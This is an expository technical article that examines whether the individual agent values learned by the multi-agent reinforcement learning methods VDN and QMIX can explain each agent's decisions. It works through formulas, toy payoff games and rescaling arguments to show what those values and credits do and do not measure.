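# Similar Individual Values in VDN and QMIX, and the Problem of Reading Each Agent's Decisions

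## Joint values, individual values and what a reader hopes to learn from them

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. The problem is cooperative because every agent receives the same reward. For example, a fleet of warehouse robots might earn one point for each parcel that reaches the loading bay, whichever robot carried it. The reward doesn't record what each robot contributed, so someone who wants to know why a particular robot turned left, or whether turning left helped, needs other information.

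One obvious place to look for the reasons behind an agent's decision is inside the agent. In a large family of methods, each agent computes a number for every action open to it and takes the action with the highest number. Researchers call these methods value decomposition, because training builds a value for the whole team out of one value per agent. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) describes value decomposition as a dominant paradigm in the field, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches two early versions of it. These are the value-decomposition network, or VDN, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues proposed in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), and QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues proposed in *QMIX* (2018). Critics say that both methods leave the agents too much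 alike for anyone to read their decisions, but whether that is right depends a good deal on what is supposed to be alike.

### The team and its action values

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each time step, the world is in some state s, and each agent i receives an observation that reveals only part of it. Each agent picks an action a_i, and these actions form a joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n). The world then moves to a new state, and the team receives a single reward r. One observation is rarely enough to act on, so each agent chooses its action based on its history h_i, the record of what it has observed and done so far. In practice, a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory, compresses that record.

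The aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, five points that arrive two steps from now count for 0.9² × 5 = 4.05. An action value is the expected return after taking a given action. For a team, the joint value Q_tot(h, a) estimates the return if agents with histories h = (h_1, …, h_n) take the joint action a now and the best available joint actions afterwards.

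Temporal-difference (TD) training fits this estimate without waiting for the episode to end. After each step the algorithm compares the value it gave beforehand with a target, which it makes from the reward that actually arrived and the value of the situation that followed:

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q_tot(h′, a′)

loss = (y − Q_tot(h, a))²

Here h′ stands for the histories one step later. An older copy of the network computes the value inside the target, so the target does not shift with every update.

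Finding the joint action with the highest value is difficult for a team. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and every further agent multiplies the count by ten. Even if the best joint action had already been computed, agents that cannot communicate could not look it up, because each has only its own history.

Sunehag and colleagues tested two simple approaches, and neither worked well. A single central learner that controls every agent tends to produce what they call a lazy agent. In their example of a two-player football team, one player has become the better scorer, and the weaker player learns to stop shooting because its shots lower the team's average reward. When each agent instead learns alone from the team reward, and a teammate scores out of its sight, it associates the reward with whatever it was doing at the time. VDN performed much better than either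 approach across the paper's seven two-player tasks.

VDN and QMIX both use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use every agent's history and even the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, remarks that nobody seems to have defined the idea formally, and takes it to cover any information or coordination that is available during training but not during execution.

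### Two ways of combining individual values

Each agent has a network that gives an individual value Q_i(h_i, a_i) to each of its own actions. VDN adds them up:

Q_tot(h, a) = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

The agents receive no individual rewards. Training applies the TD loss to the sum of their values and backpropagates the error through the sum into every agent's network.

QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network f, which also takes account of the state:

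Q_tot(h, a, s) = f(Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, Q_n(h_n, a_n); s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every i

The inequality means that f is monotonic, so raising one agent's individual value never lowers the joint value. QMIX enforces this with non-negative weights that another network computes from the state. The VDN sum is the special case in which all these derivatives equal 1.

Both designs exist to secure a property that *QTRAN* (2019) defines under the name individual-global-max, or IGM. It requires that the joint action with the highest joint value be the one that results when each agent separately picks its own highest-valued action. For VDN and QMIX the proof takes a line each:

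In VDN, the maximum of Σ Q_i(h_i, a_i) over joint actions a equals the sum of the agents' individual maxima, Σ max_{a_i} Q_i(h_i, a_i), because each agent's action appears in only one term.

QMIX combines the agents' individual values Q_1, …, Q_n into a joint value f(Q_1, …, Q_n; s), where s is the state. Raising any individual value to its maximum cannot lower f, so the maximum of f over joint actions a is f(max Q_1, …, max Q_n; s).

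*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the VDN line, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) the one for QMIX. (Strictly, f can be flat in places, and then other joint actions may tie with the one the agents pick. None can beat it.)

IGM cuts the search in the five-agent example from 100,000 joint actions to fifty individual values. It also makes the mixing network unnecessary after training, when the agents act using only their own networks. This matters quite a lot for explaining a decision afterwards, because anything the mixing network did to distinguish one agent from another can affect the decision only through the individual values it helped to train.

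IGM does not guarantee that the joint value is correct. Rashid and colleagues show this with a two-step game for two agents, in which the first agent's opening move selects one of two payoff tables. In one table every payoff is 7. In the other the payoffs are 0, 1, 1 and 8, and the agents receive the 8 only if both choose the second action. After training with full exploration, VDN estimated the 8 at only 6.51, because no sum of two separate terms fits that table, so its agents chose the table with the certain 7. QMIX learned the payoffs almost exactly, and its agents received the 8. Both methods satisfied IGM throughout, but the joint value that VDN's agents maximized was wrong. QMIX also has a limit, since it cannot exactly represent a task where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment.

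### Where researchers test these methods

Most of the evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) present in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. SMAC consists of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each allied unit and has only local observations, while the game's built-in, hand-coded AI controls the enemy units. Each scenario is named for its line-up. In 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight at close quarters.

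In the StarCraft experiments in the 2018 QMIX paper, a unit could move in four directions, stop, or attack a chosen enemy within range. The team's reward was the damage it dealt, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning, all rescaled so that a perfect episode scored 20. The reward did not indicate which unit had dealt the damage. All agents also used the same network, with a label among its inputs to identify the agent. This parameter sharing speeds up learning, but it is also a possible cause whenever agents turn out alike.

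In level-based foraging, a simpler environment, agents move around a grid containing food items, and every agent and item has a numerical level. Agents next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. If a level-2 agent and a level-1 agent are next to a level-3 item, both are needed to collect it. Because this follows directly from the rules, claims about each agent's contribution are easier to check in foraging than in a StarCraft battle.

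### What an individual value might tell a reader

Suppose a Stalker retreats when it could have fired. A reader of its individual values hopes to learn from them why it retreated and how much the retreat mattered to the team.

The values partly explain why the agent retreated. It takes its highest-valued action, so it retreated because retreating ranked highest. The action gap, the difference between its values for two actions, roughly indicates how close the choice was. A value of 7.2 for retreating against 7.1 for firing looks like a near tie, at least compared with the same agent's other gaps. But the values don't show what in the agent's history led the network to rate retreating above firing. A full explanation would have to examine how the network computes the values.

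The question of how much the action mattered is harder, and it is the one that researchers in this area call credit assignment. *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines that as the task of attributing a shared reward to the agents' individual actions, and suggests that an explicit solution could show which agents or actions were responsible for it. It is tempting to read an individual value as just such an attribution, so that a unit with a value of 9 is worth three times as much to the team as a unit with a value of 3. Nothing in the training licenses this. Sunehag and colleagues impose no constraint that an individual value be the action value for any particular reward, and Rashid and colleagues point out that it is strictly a utility, since by itself it does not estimate an expected return. Amato goes further and says that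 in VDN it can be any arbitrary number in the sum. (Under simplifying assumptions VDN does have a closed-form solution, which pins down rather more than that remark suggests.)

There is some evidence that an individual value can reflect what its own agent does. Sunehag and colleagues plotted the individual values of two VDN agents in a game called Fetch, where each agent carries items back to base and the team scores 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. The agents received only the team's reward, with no indication of who had earned it, yet each agent's value mostly rose ahead of its own pick-ups and deliveries and not its partner's. This is about as much as a reader can hope to learn from an individual value. But it is one plot from one game, and Fetch is an easy case because every reward follows from something a single agent did. When three Stalkers bring down a Zealot together,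 the 10 points for the kill are harder to divide among them.

### Values, credits and behaviour

VDN and QMIX are often criticised for making agents "homogeneous", a word that can refer to the agents' individual values Q_i, their credits or their behaviour. An agent's credit here is the derivative ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i, the rate at which the joint value changes with that agent's individual value. The three are easy to confuse, so the table illustrates the differences with invented numbers for two agents that each choose between left and right.

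| How the joint value is built | Agent 1's values (left, right) | Agent 2's values (left, right) | Credits | Actions taken | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q_1 + Q_2 | 5.00, 4.99 | 4.99, 5.00 | 1 and 1 | left, right | behaviour only |
| Q_1 + Q_2 | 10, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 and 1 | left, left | values only |
| 3Q_1 + Q_2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 3 and 1 | left, left | credits only |

In every row, two of the properties are alike or nearly alike and the third is not. Showing that any two are alike therefore doesn't establish that the third is. In the top row, a gap of 0.01 between two agents' values is enough to send the agents in opposite directions, so the size of the gap can be a misleading measure of similarity.

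Published papers add to the confusion by using "contribution" and "credit" for different quantities. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*, measure an agent's contribution by the derivative, while Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, measure it by the individual value. Two VDN agents always contribute equally by the first measure, but the agents in the middle row of the table differ tenfold by the second. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) interprets VDN as assigning credit according to how well an agent's state and action predict the team's return, and VDN agents can differ in this kind of credit. None of these quantities is necessarily what the agent's action added to the return, which is the contribution a reader has in mind.

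### The claim at full strength

Several papers criticize the older methods in general terms as opaque. *NA2Q* (Liu, Zhu and Chen, 2023) says that black-box networks make the decision process and the credit assignment hard to understand. It describes VDN as giving the agents equal credits, and QMIX as not explicitly showing its credit assignment. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge and Zhu, 2025) says much the same about the cooperative mechanism, and *QLLM* (2025) attributes limited interpretability to mixing networks. All three papers propose a replacement and start from the premise that the older methods are opaque.

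Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting QMIX* that the QMIX mixing network gives all agents nearly equal credit, even though it could assign credit unequally. Liu, Zhou and colleagues extend the argument to behaviour. They argue that if training cannot tell the agents apart, the agents learn to act alike and the team does worse. They acknowledge that other researchers blame parameter sharing, but reply that even diverse agent networks will not help much while the credits stay ambiguous.

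Combined with the complaint about opacity, these points give the strongest form of the claim, which is roughly that a team reward constrains only the joint value and nothing in VDN or QMIX encourages the agents to differ. On this view, the agents therefore end up with nearly the same credits and individual values and behave alike, and a person who can see all these numbers still cannot say why an agent acted or what its action was worth to the team.

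As the table shows, the steps in that chain do not follow logically from one another, so each needs its own evidence, but most of the published measurements are of credits. Zhao and colleagues measured derivatives of the joint value, as did Liu, Zhou and colleagues. VDN's credits need no measurement, because its joint value is the sum of the individual values and the derivative with respect to each is always 1, whatever the agents learn. In the Fetch plot, the credits are exactly equal, yet the individual values clearly separate.

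Direct measurements of the individual values are much rarer. Hu and colleagues compared them in VDN teams on SMAC-style battles, using a scale where 0 means that the agents' values are identical. The average difference between agents ranged from under 0.1 in some battles to over 0.5 in others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that VDN makes values similar whatever the task. However, their agents did not share parameters, while agents in most teams do, so it is still unclear how similar the values are in the more usual set-up.

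## Working out what an individual value means when values are summed

Judging whether the agents' values in a VDN team are too similar requires knowing what those values would be if training went perfectly. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) answers this exactly for a simplified setting, deriving a formula for the individual values that best fit the shared reward. By this formula, Amato's remark that an individual value in the sum can be any number is about half right. All of one agent's values can shift together if the other agents' values shift to compensate, but the differences between one agent's values are not arbitrary.

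### The formula for one round of training

Wang and colleagues replace VDN's many small updates with a cleaner procedure called fitted Q-iteration, which uses a fixed dataset of past steps. Each round computes the usual TD target y for every step from the previous round's values, then finds the individual values whose sum comes closest to these targets in squared error.

In the simplest case every agent sees the whole state s, and one round gives agent i the values

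Q_i(s, a_i) = E[y | s, a_i] − ((n − 1)/n) · E[y | s] + w_i(s), where w_1(s) + … + w_n(s) = 0

Here n is the number of agents and E is the average over the dataset. The first term is the average target when agent i took action a_i in state s, whatever its teammates did. The second term subtracts most of the average target in that state over all joint actions. The last term, w_i(s), can be any number and can differ between agents and states, as long as the agents' terms sum to zero in each state.

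The fraction (n − 1)/n corrects for overcounting. Each agent's first term includes the whole team's average, so summing over n agents counts that average n times instead of once. The formula removes the n − 1 extra copies by subtracting an equal share from each agent. The fit does not require equal shares, and w_i(s) covers all the other ways of dividing them.

The formula makes two assumptions. The first is that the agents in the data chose their actions independently of one another, given what they observed, and that every action had some chance of being tried. The second is that each agent's observation reveals the state. Neither assumption holds exactly in most applications, but both hold in the small games below.

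### Two agents and four payoffs

Suppose two agents each choose A or B once, and the game ends. The target is then just the team's reward: 8 for AA, 6 for AB, 2 for BA and 0 for BB, with agent 1's choice written first. The data contain all four combinations equally often.

When agent 1 chooses A, the team averages (8 + 6)/2 = 7, and when it chooses B, the team averages 1. Agent 2's averages are 5 and 3. The overall average is 4, and with two agents the formula subtracts half of it, or 2, from each of these averages. With w = 0 for both agents, agent 1's values are therefore 5 and −1, and agent 2's are 3 and 1. The table compares this solution with two others that fit the rewards equally well.

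| w for agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1's values (A, B) | Agent 2's values (A, B) | Average value of each agent | Action gap of each agent | Joint values (AA, AB, BA, BB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 5, −1 | 3, 1 | 2 and 2 | 6 and 2 | 8, 6, 2, 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 6, 0 | 2, 0 | 3 and 1 | 6 and 2 | 8, 6, 2, 0 |
| −3 and 3 | 2, −4 | 6, 4 | −1 and 5 | 6 and 2 | 8, 6, 2, 0 |

VDN's loss depends only on the joint values, so it is the same for every row. The joint values determine the gap between each agent's two action values, but not how high those values are. The row a real network ends up near depends on its starting weights and the details of training. In the first row, the agents look equally valuable. In the last, agent 2 has the higher value for both actions, so a reader might well take it for the stronger player, even though agent 1's choice makes three times as much difference to the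 team.

The averages in the first row are equal because of the convention w = 0. Under that convention, every agent's average value over the data is the team's average divided by n in any game, so similar average values among VDN agents are not evidence about whether the agents do similar things. The choice of w also affects any similarity score computed on raw values, because changing w changes the score without changing any decision.

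A reader can remove the levels by using advantages, as *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does. An agent's advantage for an action is the value of that action minus the agent's highest value. Under VDN, the individual advantages add up to the joint advantage, which is the value of the joint action minus the best joint value. In every row of the table, agent 1's advantages are 0 and −6 and agent 2's are 0 and −2, so BB falls short of AA by 6 + 2 = 8. The best joint value, 8, is split between the agents' highest values as 5 + 3, 6 + 2 or 2 + 6 depending on the row, and that split carries no information.

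### What the action gap measures

Taking the formula for two actions, a and b, of the same agent and subtracting one from the other removes both the overall average and w:

Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, b) = E[y | s, a_i = a] − E[y | s, a_i = b]

So under VDN an action gap is an amount of team reward. It is the difference between how well the team could expect to do, on average, when this agent did a and when it did b. If a VDN-trained Stalker values retreating at 7.2 and firing at 7.1, the choice was worth about 0.1 points on a scale where a perfect battle scores 20. Gaps are also comparable between agents, because every individual value enters the sum with the same weight. (A mixing network like QMIX's can stretch one agent's values and shrink another's, so this doesn't carry over.)

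The gap resembles an older idea, the difference reward, which measures an agent's effect by comparing the team's reward with what it would have been had the agent done something else. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe VDN as doing implicit counterfactual credit assignment, with the behaviour recorded in the dataset as the baseline. They use "credit" to mean the individual value, not the derivative. They note that if every joint action earns the same reward, a difference reward gives each agent nothing, while the formula with w = 0 gives each an equal share. These shares are needed for the individual values to sum to the right joint value, but they do not affect the gaps.

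This also makes the interpretation of VDN in *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* more exact. *DTE* interprets VDN as giving an agent credit to the extent that its state and action predict the team's return. If the team does equally well on average whichever action the agent takes, the gaps between its action values are zero.

But an average over what teammates did in the past can differ from what one action contributes on one occasion. The two are equal in the four-payoff game, where agent 1 adds 6 by choosing A whatever agent 2 does, because the payoffs in that game happen to be an exact sum of two separate parts.

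### When an action is good only in company

*QTRAN* introduces a one-step game without that property. Two agents each choose among three actions, and the team receives:

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 takes B | Agent 2 takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The team does best when both agents take A. With uniform data, an agent that takes A gets an average reward of (8 − 12 − 12)/3 ≈ −5.33, and one that takes B or C gets −4. The overall average is about −4.44, and the formula subtracts half of that, −2.22, giving each agent a value of about −3.11 for A and −1.78 for each of B and C. Both agents therefore avoid A, and the team gets 0 instead of 8.

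Here the agents' values are identical, as VDN's critics complain, and the agents play badly. The identical values are correct, because swapping the two agents leaves the game unchanged. The agents play badly because the sum can't represent how the value of one agent's action depends on what the other does. Action A is worth 20 more than B if the partner also takes A, and 12 less if the partner doesn't. A table with one number per action can't express both cases, and making the two agents' tables different wouldn't change that. VDN averages the cases instead, so with a partner that takes A a third of the time, A's average advantage over B is −1.33.

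*QPLEX* (2020), which proposes a more flexible way of combining individual values, also tests VDN on this game with uniform data. The learned joint values were −6.2 when both agents take A and −4.9 when only one does, as the formula predicts. The paper then tests a harder version in which the reward is 6 when both agents take B or both take C, and still 0 when one takes B and the other takes C. By the formula, B and C now have equal values for both agents, so nothing in either table would lead the agents to choose the same action. VDN failed to find the best plan in this version too.

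The VDN values printed in *QTRAN* are less tidy and come from a separate run of 20,000 steps with entirely random actions. Agent 1 ended with −2.29, −1.22 and −0.73 for its three actions, and agent 2 with −3.14, −2.29 and −2.41. Agent 1's average is about 1.2 higher than agent 2's, although the game gives neither agent an advantage. The gaps between actions are closer to the theory. Each agent values A below its other actions by between 0.73 and 1.56, where the formula gives 1.33. Some of the remaining scatter is probably due to training not having settled, but the difference in level between the agents is to be expected, because the loss does not determine it. Someone who compared the raw values would wrongly conclude that VDN had found a difference between the two agents.

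### How the training data change the gaps

The averages in the formula depend on what the partner did in the data. Suppose the partner takes A with probability p. The gap between A and B is then

20p − 12(1 − p) = 32p − 12

This difference is −1.33 at p = 1/3 (uniform data), zero at p = 3/8, and 16.8 at p = 0.9. The same agent in the same game can therefore value A slightly below B or far above it, depending only on how its partner tends to act.

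In ordinary training, the data come mostly from the agents' own current choices, with occasional random actions for exploration. If both agents already favour A, A looks good in the data and they keep favouring it, whereas A looks terrible in the data from a team that has settled on B. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the best joint policy is unique and the agents explore little enough, training has at least one resting point at which the agents follow that policy, but they don't guarantee that training will reach it. A much lower value for an action may therefore mean only that the teammates rarely chose actions that work well with it.

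When a task has more than one step, the sizes of the gaps can also become meaningless. Wang and colleagues construct a game with two states. In the first, the team earns 1 and stays if both agents take action 1, earns nothing and stays if they choose differently, and moves to a dead end with no rewards if both take action 2. If V is the current estimate of the best joint value in the first state, the correct target for both taking action 1 is 1 + γV, but with uniform data the best-fitting sum gives about 3/4 + (5/4)γV once the dead end's estimated value has faded to zero. This result becomes V in the next round, so if γ is above 0.8, each round multiplies the estimate by more than 1 and it grows without limit. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100. VDN's neural networks also diverged on this task, while the simplified procedure stayed stable when the agents generated their own data with only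 1 or 10 per cent random actions.

The agents in the diverging case still correctly prefer action 1. But their gaps grow along with V, because a gap is a difference between average targets, and the targets are wrong. A correct ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that the size of a gap corresponds to any real amount of reward.

The same loss of conditions occurs outside such toy games. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) had agents plan inspections and repairs for a system of four deteriorating components, with one agent per component. When all four components had to work, decentralised methods cost on average only 0.3 per cent more than a near-optimal central plan. When only one had to work, the average excess was 10.3 per cent, and VDN's ten training runs cost between 58.2 and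 65.9, against 50.4 for the central plan. In this second system, a repair is worth a great deal if no other agent is making one and is mostly wasted otherwise, and a sum of individual values again has to average the two cases. An engineer who saw that an agent gave "repair" a high value could not tell which case applied, unless the agent's own observations settled it.

### Data and observations in real teams

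The formula's first assumption, that the agents choose independently, holds for data from a single round of play in which each agent explores on its own. In practice it fails somewhat because training reuses old experience. If both agents preferred A early on and B later, their choices are correlated in the pooled data, even though neither agent ever observed the other. This correlation would do no harm in the four-payoff game, where a sum fits the rewards exactly whatever the mixture of choices, but it would change the values in the *QTRAN* game.

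The second assumption requires every agent's observation to reveal the state. In the preprint version of their paper, Wang and colleagues argue that SMAC comes close to meeting it, because each living unit can see nearly all the others. But in their own SMAC experiments, they added the full state to each agent's observations to make the assumption hold. They also show that a formula without either assumption would solve a broad class of least-squares problems that have no known general formula, so a comparably simple formula for the usual case is unlikely. The freedom in the levels doesn't depend on either assumption, because adding a constant to one agent's values and subtracting it from another's leaves the sum unchanged whatever the data and observations.

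### Why the values separated in Fetch

The game Fetch, from the original VDN paper, is very different from the formula's setting. Each agent sees only two squares to either side and four ahead, so it usually can't tell what its partner is doing. The two agents in the paper's plot also shared all their network weights. If summing values and sharing parameters were enough to make individual values similar, Fetch would be a good place to see it.

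Yet the values separated, and each mostly predicted its own agent's rewards. Sunehag and colleagues explain this by assuming that the team's reward is a sum of parts, each depending on one agent's observations and actions. The expected return then splits in the same way, and agent 1's part is easiest to predict from agent 1's observations. The shared network can produce different values for the two agents because it receives different observations from them.

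The agents' limited sight also makes the plot better evidence. In the formula, the offset w_i(s) can differ from state to state, so when all agents see the state, one agent's value could rise over time while another's fell by the same amount, with no effect on the joint value. A rise just before a delivery would then prove little. The agents in Fetch can't see enough for their values to offset each other like this. If agent 1's surroundings change while agent 2's stay the same, agent 2's value can't change to compensate, so agent 1's offset has to remain constant. With fully shared weights and no agent label, even a constant offset is impossible, because the network would add the same amount to both agents' values and change the sum. This argument is only approximate, because the agents sometimes do see each other. A similar plot from a SMAC battle, where each unit sees most of the others,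 would need more caution.

Sharing weights did cause problems in Checkers, another of the paper's games, where one agent earns the team 10 points for each apple it eats and its partner earns 1. Sunehag and colleagues attribute the problems to this tenfold difference in the agents' rewards, and hence in their values.

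## Working out what a monotonic mixing network does to individual values

An agent's action gap is an amount of team reward under VDN, but not under QMIX. The arithmetic inside the mixing network is short enough to follow in full, and it shows that an individual value need not mean much on its own.

### From individual values to the joint value

In the StarCraft experiments that Rashid and colleagues ran, the mixing network has one hidden layer of 32 units. It takes the individual values Q_1, …, Q_n of the actions the agents chose and computes

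z_k = W1_k1 · Q_1 + … + W1_kn · Q_n + b1_k, for each hidden unit k

Q_tot = W2_1 · ELU(z_1) + … + W2_32 · ELU(z_32) + b2

W1 is a table of weights with one row per hidden unit and one column per agent, so the 32 weights in column i multiply agent i's value. The ELU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number z into e^z − 1, which levels off at −1. Rashid and colleagues preferred it to the more common ReLU, which turns every negative number into 0. If every hidden unit received a negative number and output 0, no error signal would reach the agents.

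At every time step, separate networks called hypernetworks compute the weights and biases from the state s. The hypernetworks for W1 and W2 take the absolute value of their outputs, so a raw output of −2 becomes a weight of 2. This step alone makes the mixing network monotonic. The biases are not put through this step and can be negative. Sending the state through hypernetworks lets the joint value rise or fall with any feature of the state. If the state entered the mixing network alongside the individual values, the weights would be non-negative for the state too, so the joint value could never fall as a feature increased, even a feature such as the enemy's health.

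The chain rule then gives each agent's credit:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i = Σ_k W2_k · ELU′(z_k) · W1_ki

ELU′(z), the slope of the ELU function, is 1 where z is positive and e^z where it is negative. None of the three factors can be negative, so the credit can't be either.

A smaller network with two agents and two hidden units shows how these credits behave. Suppose that in some state the rows of W1 are (2, 1) and (0.5, 1), the hidden biases are 0 and −4, the output weights are 1 and 2, and the final bias is 0.

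| Individual values | Inputs to the hidden units | Slopes | Credits | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 5 and −2 | 1 and 0.14 | 2.14 and 1.27 | 3.27 |
| 2 and 5 | 9 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 13 |

Only agent 2's value differs between the rows, yet both credits change, from clearly unequal to identical. A credit therefore applies only to one state and one joint action, and a single figure for an agent's credit is an average over many states and joint actions.

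In a real team, it is much harder to trace how an individual value affects the joint value. With three agents, the mixing network has 161 weights and biases, all of which change with the state. The hypernetworks that set them are far larger. For teams of five, *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports 36,000 to 38,000 parameters in QMIX's mixing model.

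A further difficulty is that the agents never see the state during a battle. A Stalker at the edge of the map may have the same history, and so the same individual values, in two battles that differ only in what happens out of its sight. Its credit can still differ between them, so a gap of 0.1 between the values of retreating and firing may affect the joint value a good deal in one battle and hardly at all in the other. The final bias b2 also depends on the state, so it can give a hopeless position a low joint value even when no agent's own values are low.

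Trained mixing networks are often simpler than they could be. Rashid and colleagues plotted QMIX's learned mixing function in a battle of two Colossi against 64 Zerglings. The joint value was close to a linear function of the individual values until near the end of the 53-step episode, when it curved noticeably. With three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, it was close to linear throughout. Where the function is linear, an agent's credit doesn't depend on anyone's individual value, but it still depends on the state. That dependence seems to matter, since a version of QMIX whose mixing weights ignored the state did not match the original.

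### The same team with different values and credits

Take a trained QMIX team, multiply all of agent i's values by a positive constant c, and divide the weights in its column of W1 by c. Agent i's value reaches each hidden unit only through the product of the two, and

(W1_ki / c) · (c · Q_i) = W1_ki · Q_i

so every z_k stays the same, and so does the joint value of every joint action in every state. Because c is positive, the agent also ranks its actions as before and makes the same choices. Its action gaps, however, are now c times as large, and its credit has shrunk by the same factor.

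The effect is easiest to see with a linear mixing function. Suppose two agents each choose between A and B:

| Version | Agent 1's values (A, B) | Agent 2's values (A, B) | Credits | Joint values (AA, AB, BA, BB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 6, 3 | 3 and 1 | 12, 9, 9, 6 |
| Agent 1's values tripled | 6, 3 | 6, 3 | 1 and 1 | 12, 9, 9, 6 |
| Agent 1's values halved | 1, 0.5 | 6, 3 | 6 and 1 | 12, 9, 9, 6 |

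When both agents choose A, the original version gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 12 and the second gives 1 × 6 + 1 × 6 = 12. Someone examining the agents' values and credits would find that both differ threefold in the original but are equal across agents in the second, even though the team's behaviour and TD loss are the same in both versions.

Calling QMIX's individual values or credits homogeneous describes the set that training happened to reach, which the task does not determine. In VDN, every credit is 1, so an agent's action values can shift up or down together, but the differences between them can't be rescaled.

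Rescaling leaves some quantities unchanged. In every row of the table, agent 1's credit times its action gap is 3, which is how far the joint value falls if agent 1 switches from A to B. Where the mixing function is nonlinear, the same quantity can be found by running the network twice, once with each of the agent's actions, while holding the teammates' actions fixed. The difference between the two outputs plays roughly the same role in QMIX as the action gap does in VDN. Computing it requires the state, the teammates' actions and the mixing network, so it is worth keeping the mixing network after training if anyone may want to explain the team's decisions later.

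Changes in relative credit from state to state also survive. If two agents' credits are 3 and 1 in one state and 1 and 3 in another, no constant can make them equal in both. A claim that QMIX fails to tell its agents apart is therefore on firmer ground if it concerns how their relative credits vary across states. (Even this is not watertight. If an agent's history reveals the state, its values can stretch by different amounts in different states, and a flexible enough mixing network can compensate.)

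In the two-step game from the first section, QMIX learns a more accurate joint value than VDN, but its individual values are harder to interpret. In the game's second payoff table, with payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 8, switching to the second action adds 1 if the partner takes the first action and 7 if the partner takes the second. VDN can represent only a single gain from switching, and its learned joint values put that gain at about 4.2, close to the average of 4. QMIX learned both gains, but it represents the difference between them through the nonlinearity of the mixing function. The gap between each agent's own values for the two actions is still a single number, and by the rescaling argument it could be any positive number. This supports the remark in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an individual value merely represents an ordering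 over actions.

### What narrows the choice in training

In practice, training is more likely to produce some of these versions than others. The hypernetworks can compensate exactly for any rescaling by dividing the weights in their last layer, but whether the agents can produce that rescaling depends on parameter sharing. An agent with its own network can triple its values by tripling its last layer. If all the agents share one network, that change triples every agent's values. The shared network could still use the agent label to stretch a single agent's values, but nothing in the loss favors this. Ratios between agents' values are therefore somewhat more informative in a team that shares parameters, although the common scale remains arbitrary.

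Initialisation also tends to make the credits similar across agents, because each credit is a sum of random terms over 32 hidden units. If the raw outputs for W1 and W2 start out independent and normally distributed, and the hidden units start on the straight part of the ELU function, the standard deviation of the agents' credits is about 17 per cent of their mean. So if researchers later measure nearly equal credits in a QMIX team, the credits may have stayed near their initial values.

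There is direct evidence that a mixing network's structure affects what it learns. Rashid and colleagues compared two linear mixing networks, one with a single layer of weights and one with two. Both can represent the same functions, because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one. But the two-layer network learned faster in a test on random data, and on SMAC it closed most of the gap between the single-layer network and QMIX. QMIX's lead over simpler methods on SMAC is therefore weak evidence that it divides credit more informatively.

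### QPLEX and QFIX

If the payoff for both agents choosing the first action in the table above changes from 0 to 2, each agent's best action depends on its partner's, and QMIX can no longer fit all four payoffs because its mixing function must be monotonic. Several newer methods relax this constraint, which makes the joint value more accurate but may not make the individual values easier to interpret.

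QPLEX works with the agents' advantages A_i, which are 0 for an agent's best action and negative for its others. Leaving out some redundant steps, it computes

Q_tot(h, a) = V(h) + λ_1(h, a) · A_1(h_1, a_1) + … + λ_n(h, a) · A_n(h_n, a_n)

where V(h) is the value of the best joint action and every λ_i is positive. Unlike QMIX's weights, the λ_i can depend on the whole joint action. The best joint action still consists of the agents' own best actions, because any departure from them subtracts something. But the amount subtracted can be anything, so QPLEX can represent practically every joint value that satisfies IGM.

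The *QTRAN* game shows how this affects the individual values. The team earns 8 if both agents take A, −12 if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. We can give each agent an advantage of 0 for A and −1 for B and C. If only agent 2 switches from A, the joint value must fall by 20, so the weight λ_2 must be 20. If both switch, it must fall by 8, so the weights can be 4 each. The same advantage of −1 therefore represents a loss of 20 in one case and part of a loss of 8 in the other. An advantage of −100 would work equally well with smaller weights.

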